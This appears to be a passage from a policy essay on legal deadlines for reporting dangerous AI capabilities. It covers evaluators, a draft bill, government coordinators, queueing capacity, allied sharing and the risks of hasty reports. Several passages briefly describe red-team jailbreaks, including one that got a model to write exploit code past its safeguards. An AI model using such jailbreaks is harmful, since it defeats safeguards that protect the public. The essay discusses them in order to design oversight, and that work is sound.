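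Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the first tier need its approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. If SecureBio found an alarming result, being allowed to tell a government office privately would matter more than being allowed to publish, since nobody should publish instructions for misuse anyway.

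A confidentiality clause can hinder such reports. Anthropic's (2026) *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, would forbid evaluators from disclosing confidential information, including "matters of national security", but would otherwise leave them largely free to publish. A finding that a model can help build a biological weapon is such a matter, so any law that adopts this wording should state that no contract or confidentiality duty prevents a report to the coordinator.

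Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank examiner already works for the regulator. METR's team is also closed off from the rest of METR, so even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's findings. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder for the team to learn whether another company's model has the same ability. A coordinator that received reports from several evaluators could make that comparison.

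### Whom should the evaluator tell first?

Telling the developer first has advantages. Its staff know their own test systems and can quickly spot an error such as the missing password check in the earlier water company example. They can also restrict the model that afternoon, faster than any official could. But the developer can delay the report by repeatedly asking for another test, and the evaluator has a reason to agree. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, so an evaluator that causes trouble may not get the next contract.

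An evaluator that told only the government would avoid this pressure. But staff and perhaps customers would keep using a dangerous model while officials decided whom to call, and the officials might be unable to repeat the test without the developer's help.

Evaluators should send the same short notice to the developer and the government coordinator on the same day. The developer can then restrict the model and send the coordinator its objections, but it can't delay the notice. Developers would resent these reports less if every evaluator had the same legal duty, because they couldn't avoid it by hiring a different firm. However, an evaluator with good reason to think that the developer is hiding results or altering records should be free to notify only the government.

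An evaluator could follow the two limits suggested earlier for a new office: 24 hours for a severe capability that outsiders can already access, and seven days for other serious findings. The clock should start when the evaluator's own results no longer let it rule out the capability. These deadlines should be workable because the evaluator has no launch to protect and the first notice is short.

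### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft bill that would set a legal deadline for evaluators. Politico described a leaked version on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their frontier models. If they determined that a model posed an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

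The 72-hour deadline is short, but it starts only when the evaluator finishes the whole assessment, so a report can come weeks after the result. Suppose an evaluator begins work in late March 2027 and sees a model complete a realistic attack on a power utility on Monday 5 April. If it finishes the assessment on Friday 30 April, its report is due on Monday 3 May, 28 days after the result and almost a quarter of the way through a four-month lead time. A seven-day limit starting from the result would have required a notice by 12 April. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, credits the draft with keeping auditors employed on a continuing basis, which is good for access but makes it harder to tell when an assessment is complete.

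The word "imminent" narrows the duty further. A model kept inside a company with good safeguards may pose no imminent risk even if it can plan a devastating attack. Defenders would benefit most from a warning at that stage, but the evaluator might owe no report until the company prepared to release the model or lost control of it.

The word "enumerated" limits the duty to listed subjects. The June framework lists biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. It does not list chemical weapons. If the draft uses the same list, an evaluator who found that a model could help make a nerve agent would have no duty to report it within 72 hours.

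The draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk that meets California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The evaluator's duty may well use the same figures. According to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026), the draft preserves the government's powers under other laws, so Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) goes too far in objecting that the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people. But the threshold would be too high for a private warning, because a half-page notice doesn't need the strong evidence of great harm that blocking a product does.

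#### Payment, licences and critics

The draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. This would bar a bonus for a clean report, but evaluators could still hope to have their contracts renewed. Bullock also objects that Commerce would register evaluators without licensing them. In a comment that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Such an evaluator might rarely find anything to report. Bullock still called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered.

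The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules would give evaluators their own incentive to report weaknesses. Under the U.S. House text, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it showed that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Losing a licence is also a more sensible penalty than Moran's fine of up to $2 million a day, which could bankrupt a small non-profit. But Commerce might hesitate to revoke licences while qualified evaluators are scarce, and the June framework acknowledges that a mature group of them does not yet exist.

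Other critics focused on what would happen after the report, when the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Nathan Calvin, also quoted by thezvi, called the standard of proof "absurdly high", partly because the department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that officials never use the power. He described the aim as a court order "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment" (thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

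If an evaluator's report may become the main evidence for shutting down its client's product, the evaluator will want to be very sure before sending it, which may delay the warning. A law could reduce this problem by separating the first notice from the formal assessment and barring the Commerce Department from seeking an order based on the notice alone.

Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, said the draft was weaker than Anthropic's framework, and in places weaker than existing state law, including on reporting timelines. The framework would give developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. But the draft goes further than the framework on evaluators. The framework has them publish reviews of a developer's risk reports but places no 72-hour duty on them.

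Anthropic has since moved closer to its critics' position on licensing. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory tests by state agencies or licensed third parties, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* says he also proposed embedded evaluators and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors.

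Such a wait would give evaluators time to report before a company relied on the model for that research. Anthropic plans to try a shorter wait of 14 days from the end of training. Under the draft bill's timing, an evaluator that started on the first day and took more than 11 days to finish could lawfully report after the wait had ended.

### When evaluator and developer disagree

Suppose an evaluator finds that a novice could use an unreleased model to attack hospital networks. The evaluator thinks hundreds of people could plausibly die, while the developer thinks hospitals would switch to paper records and few people would die. Under the illustrative scheme set out earlier, the evaluator's estimate would make the first notice due in three days, while the developer's would leave the finding for the next quarterly summary, perhaps three months away. Whether defenders hear in time to prepare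 therefore depends on whose estimate is used.

Outsiders may not be able to tell who is right. Anthropic described the jailbreak that prompted June's order against Fable 5 as narrow. LawAI, the think tank where Bullock works, wrote that whether the order was wise depended on whose account of the vulnerability one accepted.

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed an independent panel to settle disputes over AI flaws. Such a panel could also help with capability reports, but only after they are submitted. If the parties had to wait for its ruling, a developer could delay reporting for weeks by disputing every finding. When the two sides rate a finding differently, the more serious rating should set the deadline, and the notice should include the developer's objection. The coordinator can then ask government testers to repeat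 the work, though a false alarm will take up some of their time.

This rule gives evaluators a lot of influence, and some will use it badly. An evaluator that fears losing its licence may call every finding severe, much as sponsors of cancer trials flooded the FDA with uninformative reports. The coordinator could publish how often each evaluator's urgent findings were confirmed, without describing the findings. The June framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and perhaps assign highly rated ones to developers at random. Random assignment would also make it harder for a developer to drop an evaluator for disagreeing with it.

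Secrecy makes these disputes harder to resolve. CNA reports that a person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. A developer might reasonably remove such details from a public report, but it should not be able to withhold them from the coordinator if the evaluator relied on them to rate the danger.

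### Independent researchers

A legal duty to report is a poor fit for independent researchers. The state does not know who they are, many live abroad, and few have lawyers or staff who could tell them whether a strange output amounts to a dual-use capability. A deadline could discourage both companies and independent researchers from testing. The law could require companies to test anyway, but it can't sensibly require a graduate student to do so.

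Lawmakers can make reporting easier instead. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), written with specialists in software security, machine learning and law, recommends standard forms for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and better ways of sending reports to everyone a flaw affects. Sending reports to everyone affected is important for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on several others.

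A programme that takes reports of flaws may still reject a report of a capability. If a researcher finds that a model is extremely good at breaking into industrial controllers, the developer may answer that the model is working as intended. The reporting channel should therefore explicitly accept reports of capabilities as well as reports of safeguard failures.

Legal protection has to come partly from the government, because a company can promise not to sue a researcher or close their account, but it can't promise that a prosecutor won't charge them. A statute could protect people who test in good faith, do not touch other people's data, and stop once they have shown that the capability exists. The protection could also depend on telling the coordinator before publishing and within, say, seven days of recognising the danger. A researcher who reported later would lose the guarantee of protection,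 but reporting late would not itself be an offence.

The binding deadline should fall on the developer that receives the report. Suppose a researcher reports that a released model can guide a novice through a severe attack. The developer might have to acknowledge the report within two days of receiving it, and rule out the capability, with an explanation, within a week of receiving it. If it did not rule out the capability, its own time limit for reporting would start, and its notice would be due one day later because the capability is severe and the model is already public.

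Eight days is a long time when any customer can reach the danger, so the researcher should be able to send the coordinator a copy of the first message. The copy also protects the researcher if the developer never answers. O'Brien and colleagues want companies to disclose how quickly they respond to outsiders, and the coordinator could check those figures against its own copies.

Companies will object that they can't investigate every report within a week, and the experience of curl's maintainers suggests that many reports will be worthless. The full duty could apply only to reports that name the model, describe what it did and include enough detail to repeat the test. Companies could reject the rest with a one-sentence reply.

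### Should publication have a fixed date?

In software security, the finder's threat to publish after about 90 days pressures the maker to fix the flaw. The same approach can work for a jailbreak, because the developer can change the safeguards before the researcher publishes the details. The fix may take less than 90 days, since the developer runs the model on its own servers and users don't have to install an update.

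The underlying capability is different because much of the repair happens outside the company and may take more or less than 90 days. If defenders need 110 days, publishing on day 90 leaves them exposed for 20. If they need only 60, the researcher stays silent for a month needlessly. Publishing early would also harm people who had no part in the developer's delay.

Open-weight models are even harder to set deadlines for, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied. Hostile users may find the capability themselves within weeks, so delaying disclosure for long prevents little harm and leaves small organisations without a warning. Even so, a researcher can usually tell defenders what to protect without publishing the method.

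Indefinite secrecy would be a mistake too. A researcher who could never publish would have no way to put pressure on a developer or an office that ignored the report, and might publish at once. It would be better to review the secrecy on a fixed date, day 90. The coordinator would then have to either tell the researcher which repairs were unfinished and set a new date, or agree to publication. If the coordinator missed the review, the researcher could announce that a serious finding existed and that the office had not responded, without naming the model or the type of attack. METR's right to dispute a redaction without revealing its contents works in much the same way.

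### Government testers

In November 2024 the US and UK institutes published their first joint test of a model before its release, an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90 per cent of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36 per cent of the apprentice-level ones. It did worse than human experts on biological research questions, though it sometimes beat them when it had specialist software. Testers also used jailbreaks to get answers that the model should have refused to give (FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*).

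A capability report would contain findings like these. The US institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before and after release. The results show what the testers learned, but not when they told Anthropic or whether they told agencies such as CISA before telling the public. Without those dates, outsiders cannot judge whether government testers pass on findings faster than companies do.

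The Fable 5 episode gives some reason for doubt. Government testers had reportedly approved the model, yet LawAI writes that the government was "apparently caught by surprise" by the vulnerability days later. The testers may have missed it, or they may have seen something similar and either judged it minor or told an office that did not pass it on. Each explanation would require a different remedy, and only a dated record of results and notices could show which is right.

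A government tester should meet the same deadlines as a contracted evaluator, counted from when it gets its own result rather than when it finishes a polished report. It should tell the developer and the coordinator on the same day. This is easier to require of government testers than of private evaluators, because government testers have no clients to lose.

An evaluator risks losing access, because a company that lends its model voluntarily may decline next time if the last test led to an export-control order. Their agreement should therefore specify in advance which findings the evaluator must report, to whom and how soon. The UK institute tests American models and may find a danger to both countries, so its agreements would need to let it warn British defenders and the American coordinator at once, without first asking the developer for permission.

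## What deadlines should bind the government that receives the report?

Even if a company reports a dangerous capability on time, the power utilities at risk may hear nothing for weeks, because the report has to pass through several government offices first. A deadline that binds only companies can shift the delay from the company to the government. Moran's bill has this weakness, since it requires Commerce to tell congressional leaders about an imminent risk within 48 hours but sets no deadline for telling an agency that could reduce the risk.

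### Six steps after a report arrives

Officials have to do six things with a capability report, and each can have its own deadline. The deadlines below are illustrative and are given in calendar days.

| Step | Limit | If officials miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report | 24 hours | The sender may go straight to the responsible agency |
| Sort it by subject and urgency | 2 days from receipt | The reporting system forwards it unsorted |
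| Pass it to the responsible agency | 1 day after sorting | The reporting system forwards it |
| Verify it, or decide what to do without verification | 7 days | A named senior official must decide whether to send a provisional warning |
| Warn defenders | 3 days after that decision | The National Security Council takes over |
| Answer the reporter | 14 days from receipt | The reporter may complain to the agency's inspector general |

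A finding that is both severe and already exposed would need faster handling, with someone on duty at weekends.

The acknowledgement gives the sender dated proof that it reported on time, so nobody can later blame it for a delay inside the government. The final answer matters because a company that never hears back has less reason to write its next report carefully, and an independent researcher who hears nothing may decide that nobody is reading the reports and publish instead.

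A deadline for passing reports along works only if one office is responsible for each kind of danger. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a working group for each, led by a single agency: CISA for cyberattacks, the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear weapons. The biological group would include 11 other bodies, including offices of the State Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The coordinator could save time by sending a report to the whole group at once, but each of the 12 recipients may assume that another is dealing with it. The deadline should therefore bind the lead agency.

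### Can 15 people keep up?

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a coordinator would need 15 full-time staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. Staff would cost $6 million, at $400,000 each, and technology another $1.5 million. The estimate is rough because no such coordinator has ever existed and the figures are adapted from the budget for CISA's work on software vulnerabilities.

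O'Brien and colleagues expect most early reports to come from 5 to 10 companies, each testing its models about once a quarter for several capabilities. If every company reported separately on six areas of risk each quarter, the office would receive 120 to 240 reports a year. Reports from the public could push the total much higher, though O'Brien and colleagues expect them to be less credible.

Assume that 10 of the 15 staff handle reports for 220 days a year and that each report takes three person-days. (These are assumptions, not figures from the proposal.) The office then has 2,200 person-days and can handle about 730 reports. Well before it reaches that number, though, reports start to wait. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before anyone starts on a report:

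*W* = *C* × *s* / (*n* − *a*)

Here *s* is the average handling time (3 days), *n* is the number of staff (10), *a* is the average number of staff needed to keep up with incoming reports, and *C* is the chance that all staff are busy when a report arrives. At 660 reports a year, *a* is 9 and *C* is 67 per cent, so the average wait is 2 working days. The formula assumes that reports arrive at random, that handling times vary randomly and that one person handles each report.

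| Reports a year | Person-days needed | Share of capacity | Average wait before work starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 14% | Practically none |
| 500 | 1,500 | 68% | A fifth of a working day |
| 660 | 1,980 | 90% | 2 working days |
| 700 | 2,100 | 95% | 5.5 working days |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 136% | Grows all year |

With 1,000 reports, the office would end its first year with a backlog of about 267. A new report would then wait 80 working days, or 16 weeks, which is almost all of a four-month lead time. With 100 reports, the staff would have nothing to triage most of the time and could build relationships with companies and agencies instead, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

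Reports will probably arrive in clusters, because companies tend to react to each other's launches. Suppose five companies release models in the same week and each sends eight reports. At three person-days per report, ten people would take 12 working days to clear all 40, even if the office is nearly idle for the rest of the year. The most urgent report might be opened last, since nobody knows how urgent a report is until someone reads it.

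The coordinator can avoid much of this by quickly sorting all the reports before starting the full work. If sorting takes half a day of the three days each report needs, ten people can sort all 40 reports in two working days and then start on the most serious. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest standard forms, and electronic signatures that flag reports from companies and known experts as high priority. A rule that has every company file its quarterly summary on 30 June would create a rush, so the coordinator should give each company a different week.

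### From an evaluator's finding to a warning

In O'Brien and colleagues' cyber scenario, a report goes from a company to the coordinator and then to CISA, which verifies it. The chain in the table starts with an outside evaluator and adds a warning to a power utility at the end. All the durations are assumptions. The 28 days in the first column come from the earlier example of an evaluator that reports only after finishing its assessment. The 16 days for sorting are the 12 working days from the busy-week example above, converted to calendar days.

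| Step, in days | No limits | Limit on the evaluator only | Limits on the evaluator and coordinator | Limits on the evaluator and every office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator sends its notice | 28 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Coordinator sorts it | 16 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Coordinator passes it to CISA | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| CISA verifies it | 21 | 21 | 21 | 7 |
| Officials clear a warning for release | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
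| Utility receives and reads it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **93** | **72** | **54** | **23** |
| Left of a 122-day lead time | 29 | 50 | 68 | 99 |

Without limits, the evaluator's step is the slowest. A seven-day limit on the evaluator saves three weeks, but the government then accounts for 62 of the remaining 72 days. Once the coordinator has limits too, verification and clearance take 41 of the 54 days. If the repair takes 90 days, the utility must hear by day 32 to finish before the capability spreads, and only the schedule in the last column meets that date.

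Clearance can be slow because a finding may draw on classified information that most utility staff cannot see. Hersman recommends using "tear lines", which separate the secret part of a document from a version that officials can share more widely, and automatically lowering the classification level after a set time. An agency could write the shareable version first, while its testers are still working.

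For a 110-day repair, the utility must receive a warning by day 12, so even 23 days is too slow. Officials could meet that date only by warning the utility before verification was complete. If the evaluator reported in three days and officials sent a provisional warning without waiting for CISA's seven-day check, the warning would arrive on day 12. Such a warning should go only to the few organisations that can start preparing cheaply, such as the maker of the vulnerable equipment and the largest utilities.

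Short deadlines are harder to meet for biological capabilities, because checking them can require slow experiments. Suppose a laboratory needs 60 days to check whether a model's design for a toxin works. Even if every other step went as fast as possible, a DNA synthesis firm would not be warned until day 76, and a stricter deadline would not speed up the experiment. The seven-day limit should therefore apply to the decision about whether to warn firms. Officials could ask firms to check certain kinds of order by hand for two months, and the firms could stop if the laboratory finds that the design does not work.

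The government may also have too little time to test the model before release. An earlier draft of June's executive order would have given officials 90 days to review an advanced model before release, but the final version allows 30. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the change a "game changer" for companies because they could comply without delaying releases. He said lawyers had told him the 30 days were calendar days (Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026)). Thirty days is enough for most of the cyber tests described earlier, but a 60-day biological check would end a month after other organisations could have received the model.

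### Which office should receive the reports?

O'Brien and colleagues want a coordinator with technical expertise, good relationships with companies and agencies, independence and very strong security. Their 2024 comparison of existing offices is still useful, but some of those offices have changed a lot since then. The table also includes Hersman's proposed fusion centre, where cleared staff from government and companies would work together.

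| Candidate | Speed | Expertise | Security and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce | Received reports under the 2023 order but shared little | AI and chips, from export controls | Companies may fear its power over their models |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce | Already tests models, but cannot make anyone act | AI testing | Not a regulator; now closer to the White House |
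| CISA, Homeland Security | Existing channels to utilities and agencies | Cyber; its parent department also covers biological and chemical threats | Used to handling sensitive cyber reports |
| Energy Department | Its AI office was much smaller than the alternatives in 2024 | Nuclear weapons and AI evaluation | Classified test facilities |
| New fusion centre | Must first hire and clear staff | Would combine intelligence with companies' findings | Classified from the start |

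In 2024 Kraprayoon and colleagues preferred the Bureau of Industry and Security because it was already receiving reports, though they acknowledged that it lacked both the mandate and the resources to coordinate them. The bureau lost that advantage when the 2023 order ended. After the June order against Fable 5, a company might also hesitate to send the bureau an alarming result, because the bureau administers export controls.

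The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the best claim to expertise. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the center is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order, but their evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision. A coordinator with so little influence could verify a report within a week and still fail to get a warning sent.

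The center has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said a White House office had recently asked the center to report to that office informally. Critics fear political staff could alter or mute its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Being closer might also speed up the few reports that need the president's attention.

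Money is a more immediate problem. CAISI receives $10 million a year, so an $8 million coordinator would use four fifths of its budget. H.R. 9363, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June, would give the center $20 million a year, enough for its present work and a coordinator. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The president's science adviser told lawmakers at the same hearing that the government struggles to recruit testers because private companies pay much more.

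CISA is the obvious office to warn utilities, but the administration has cut cybersecurity agencies and given the new vulnerability clearinghouse to the Treasury. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, called that choice "deeply concerning" because neither AI nor cybersecurity is a core Treasury competence (CIO Dive). The Treasury must consult CISA and the NSA, so the clearinghouse could still be a useful destination for cyber findings (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). But the Treasury did not specifically request funding for the clearinghouse for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service.

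A fusion centre would suit biological findings best, since companies need to compare their results with secret intelligence about real weapons programmes. It would also take the longest to build. Hersman expects security clearances for company staff to remain slow and limited to a few US citizens. She would start with biology and prefers a practical stopgap to an ideal institution built too late.

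The best stopgap is probably a coordinator inside CAISI with its own budget and a permanent director, because CAISI can understand test results and has no power to punish the companies that send them. The law should require the coordinator to pass severe findings to the lead agency without waiting for White House approval, and to use the Energy Department's secure facilities for the most sensitive ones. If Congress will not give the coordinator that independence, CISA would be the safer choice for cyber reports, but another agency would have to receive the biological ones.

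### Do agencies meet their own deadlines?

The government's record on deadlines in 2026 is mixed. June's executive order gave CISA until 2 July to issue binding directives on federal cybersecurity. CISA issued its main one on 10 June, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. That was only eight days after the order, so CISA had presumably started work before the order set a deadline.

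The same order gave several agencies until 1 August to write the voluntary framework for reviewing models. They reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The agencies may have roughly met their deadline, but evaluators cannot look up what officials have promised to do, or by when.

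CISA's rule on cyber incidents, more than four years in the making, shows how late an agency can be when it has to write rules for hundreds of thousands of organisations. Handling one report is a much smaller job, so public health authorities are a closer comparison. In the 7-1-7 studies, they usually passed on news of an outbreak within a day. These cases don't show how an American office would handle secret reports about AI, but they suggest that short limits are realistic for routine steps and optimistic for anything that several agencies must approve.

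Automatic consequences for missed deadlines are more useful than fines or lawsuits, because they get the report moving again without anyone having to prove fault. If the coordinator does not sort a report within two days, the reporting system can forward it to all the likely lead agencies, although more people would then see a sensitive document. If an agency does not decide whether to warn by its deadline, the decision can pass to a named official above it. Fining a late agency would achieve little, because the money would only move from one public account to another. A court can order an agency to act, but a lawsuit could easily outlast a four-month lead time.

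Every quarter, the coordinator should also publish how many reports it received and how long each step took, without describing the findings. An inspector general could check the figures against the time-stamped records. Congress would then know whether the office needs more staff or better management. A company that reports on time should keep its legal protections however long the government then takes.

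The Super Intelligence Force could propose such limits in its recommendations to the president, which are due within 120 days of 4 October, around the start of February 2027. Jay Clayton, who leads it, wants a timely incident-reporting process that helps companies and agencies coordinate their responses (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). The force's charter reportedly also proposes examining whether laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*), but none of those categories covers a dangerous test result.

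### Passing reports to allied governments

Warning only American defenders leaves part of the danger in place. A utility in Manchester may use the same control equipment as one in Ohio, and someone trying to make a pathogen can order DNA from whichever country screens orders least carefully.

Britain is the natural first partner for the United States to exchange warnings with. The two countries' institutes have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, and the UK institute often finds flaws that other government agencies miss. Transformer notes that the published documentation for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American one. The UK institute also has almost six times the funding (the Associated Press says about eight times) and more than three times the staff. The United States would therefore probably receive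 valuable warnings as well as send them.

Hersman thinks a fully joint centre would take too long to negotiate. She would instead link the existing institutes and perhaps later add the rest of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group that also includes Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Export controls are an obstacle because they can apply even to transfers to allies. The unpublished American framework may be another, since Conner says it is still unclear whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute could lose the early access that lets it find these flaws.

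A deadline for sharing with allies should apply to the warning, not the whole report. Allies need to know what to protect, but the full report also describes the company's computing resources and safeguards. If officials warned American utilities on day 23 and only then began a separate 20-day clearance for allies, British utilities would hear on day 46, allowing the same three days for delivery and reading. It would be faster to clear one version for both countries and send it to both on the same day, unless a named official objected in writing. The coordinator should agree with companies in advance on the list of countries, because a company that doesn't know which governments will read its report may leave out details that the American testers need.

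## Can a deadline do harm?

A deadline makes a company hand over dangerous information early, while its staff may still be unsure what they have found. The information could be wrong, someone could steal or misuse it, and officials could act against the company that sent it. Some of these harms have occurred under other reporting rules, or without any rule.

### Secrecy and theft

Since September 2021, China has required companies doing business there to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them, whether the flaws are in their own products or in products they use. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, found that the ministry shares these reports with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners can read them. Those partners include a military contractor connected to the hack of the American health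 insurer Anthem, and an office of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service.

It is harder to show that Chinese hackers have used the reports. Microsoft said in 2022 that groups based in China were using more zero-days (flaws for which no fix exists), and called this a "likely" result of the rule. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* counts 12 Chinese uses of zero-days in 2023 and only 5 in 2024. The company, which sells threat intelligence, suggests that China may be saving its best flaws for a crisis. That could be true, but it is hard to test a theory that fits both a rise and a fall in use. The counts also include only attacks that somebody detected and traced to China. In *Cyber menu 2025*, Estonia's cybersecurity authority, RIA, still calls China the biggest exploiter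 of zero-days.

There is better evidence that defenders lost information. One Chinese database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso conclude that the ministry was probably not passing such reports on to the equipment's makers. At least one foreign company that obeyed the rule said it received no reports in return of flaws others had found in its products.

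The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets a shorter deadline but applies in fewer situations. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to send an early warning once they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. They must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. In October 2023, during negotiations over the law, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter, fearing that governments would build up a store of unrepaired flaws that intelligence agencies could use and thieves could steal. The final law kept the 24-hour limit, but the first warning needs very little technical detail. It is too early to tell whether the experts were right.

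A rule for AI can reduce the danger of a stolen report by requiring companies to disclose that a capability exists but withhold the method. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, told The Record that the most troubling part of China's rule was the duty to send *all* the technical details within two days. Those details would give a thief a way into a product, whereas a notice that a model took over simulated water pumps in 4 of 10 runs would provide neither the model nor the prompts. The first notice should therefore contain no prompts, attack code or genetic sequences. Government testers who need them could examine them at the company so that the coordinator never holds a copy, although this would make checking slower.

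A hostile intelligence service that obtained the coordinator's files could learn which company's models were most worth stealing, even if the files left out methods. The coordinator's own government might also misuse them. Moran's bill lets the Commerce Department share reports with intelligence agencies and has no clause against using them to plan attacks. Congress should add one, because a company that expects its report to help a hacking operation has good reason to put as little as possible in it.

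Cary and Del Rosso also doubt that the US government would gain much by collecting software flaws, partly because makers took an average of only nine days to fix a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019. Their argument is weaker for AI capabilities. If defenders have about four months before a capability spreads, the government has much more time to use what it learns.

### Hurried errors

A hurried report can be accurate and still mislead. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, Amazon had found a gap in the safeguards but not an unusual capability.

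Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response "way out of line" with its contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

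A first notice should therefore state whether the sender has tried the same task on models that are already available, and what happened. This testing need not take long. On the day of the government's order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed the same level of ability.

A common scale for jailbreak severity would also help, since Anthropic points out that companies and governments have no agreed way to describe it. Its proposed scale considers how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could learn to use the jailbreak. Somebody other than the developer should check the scores, since the developer will usually prefer low ones.

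An alarm can also take up the time of the people who should be dealing with the problem. Within two days of the order, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington to meet officials. The company later trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding requests more often.

How sure should a company be before it reports? Let *p* be the chance that the finding is real, *B* the benefit of warning defenders a week earlier if it is, and *C* the harm of a false alarm. Reporting now is better than waiting a week if

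*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

The harm from hasty reporting depends mostly on what officials do with an unconfirmed notice. Suppose that an earlier warning is worth $3 million. If a false alarm occupies only four government testers for a week, at about $31,000, the company should report a finding that has just over a 1 per cent chance of being real. If officials respond by shutting down a product that earns $5 million a day for 18 days, a false alarm causes $90 million of harm, and the company should be 97 per cent sure before reporting.

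### Fear of retaliation

No report from Anthropic prompted the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though the order gives companies an obvious reason to fear reporting. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company about the jailbreak first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

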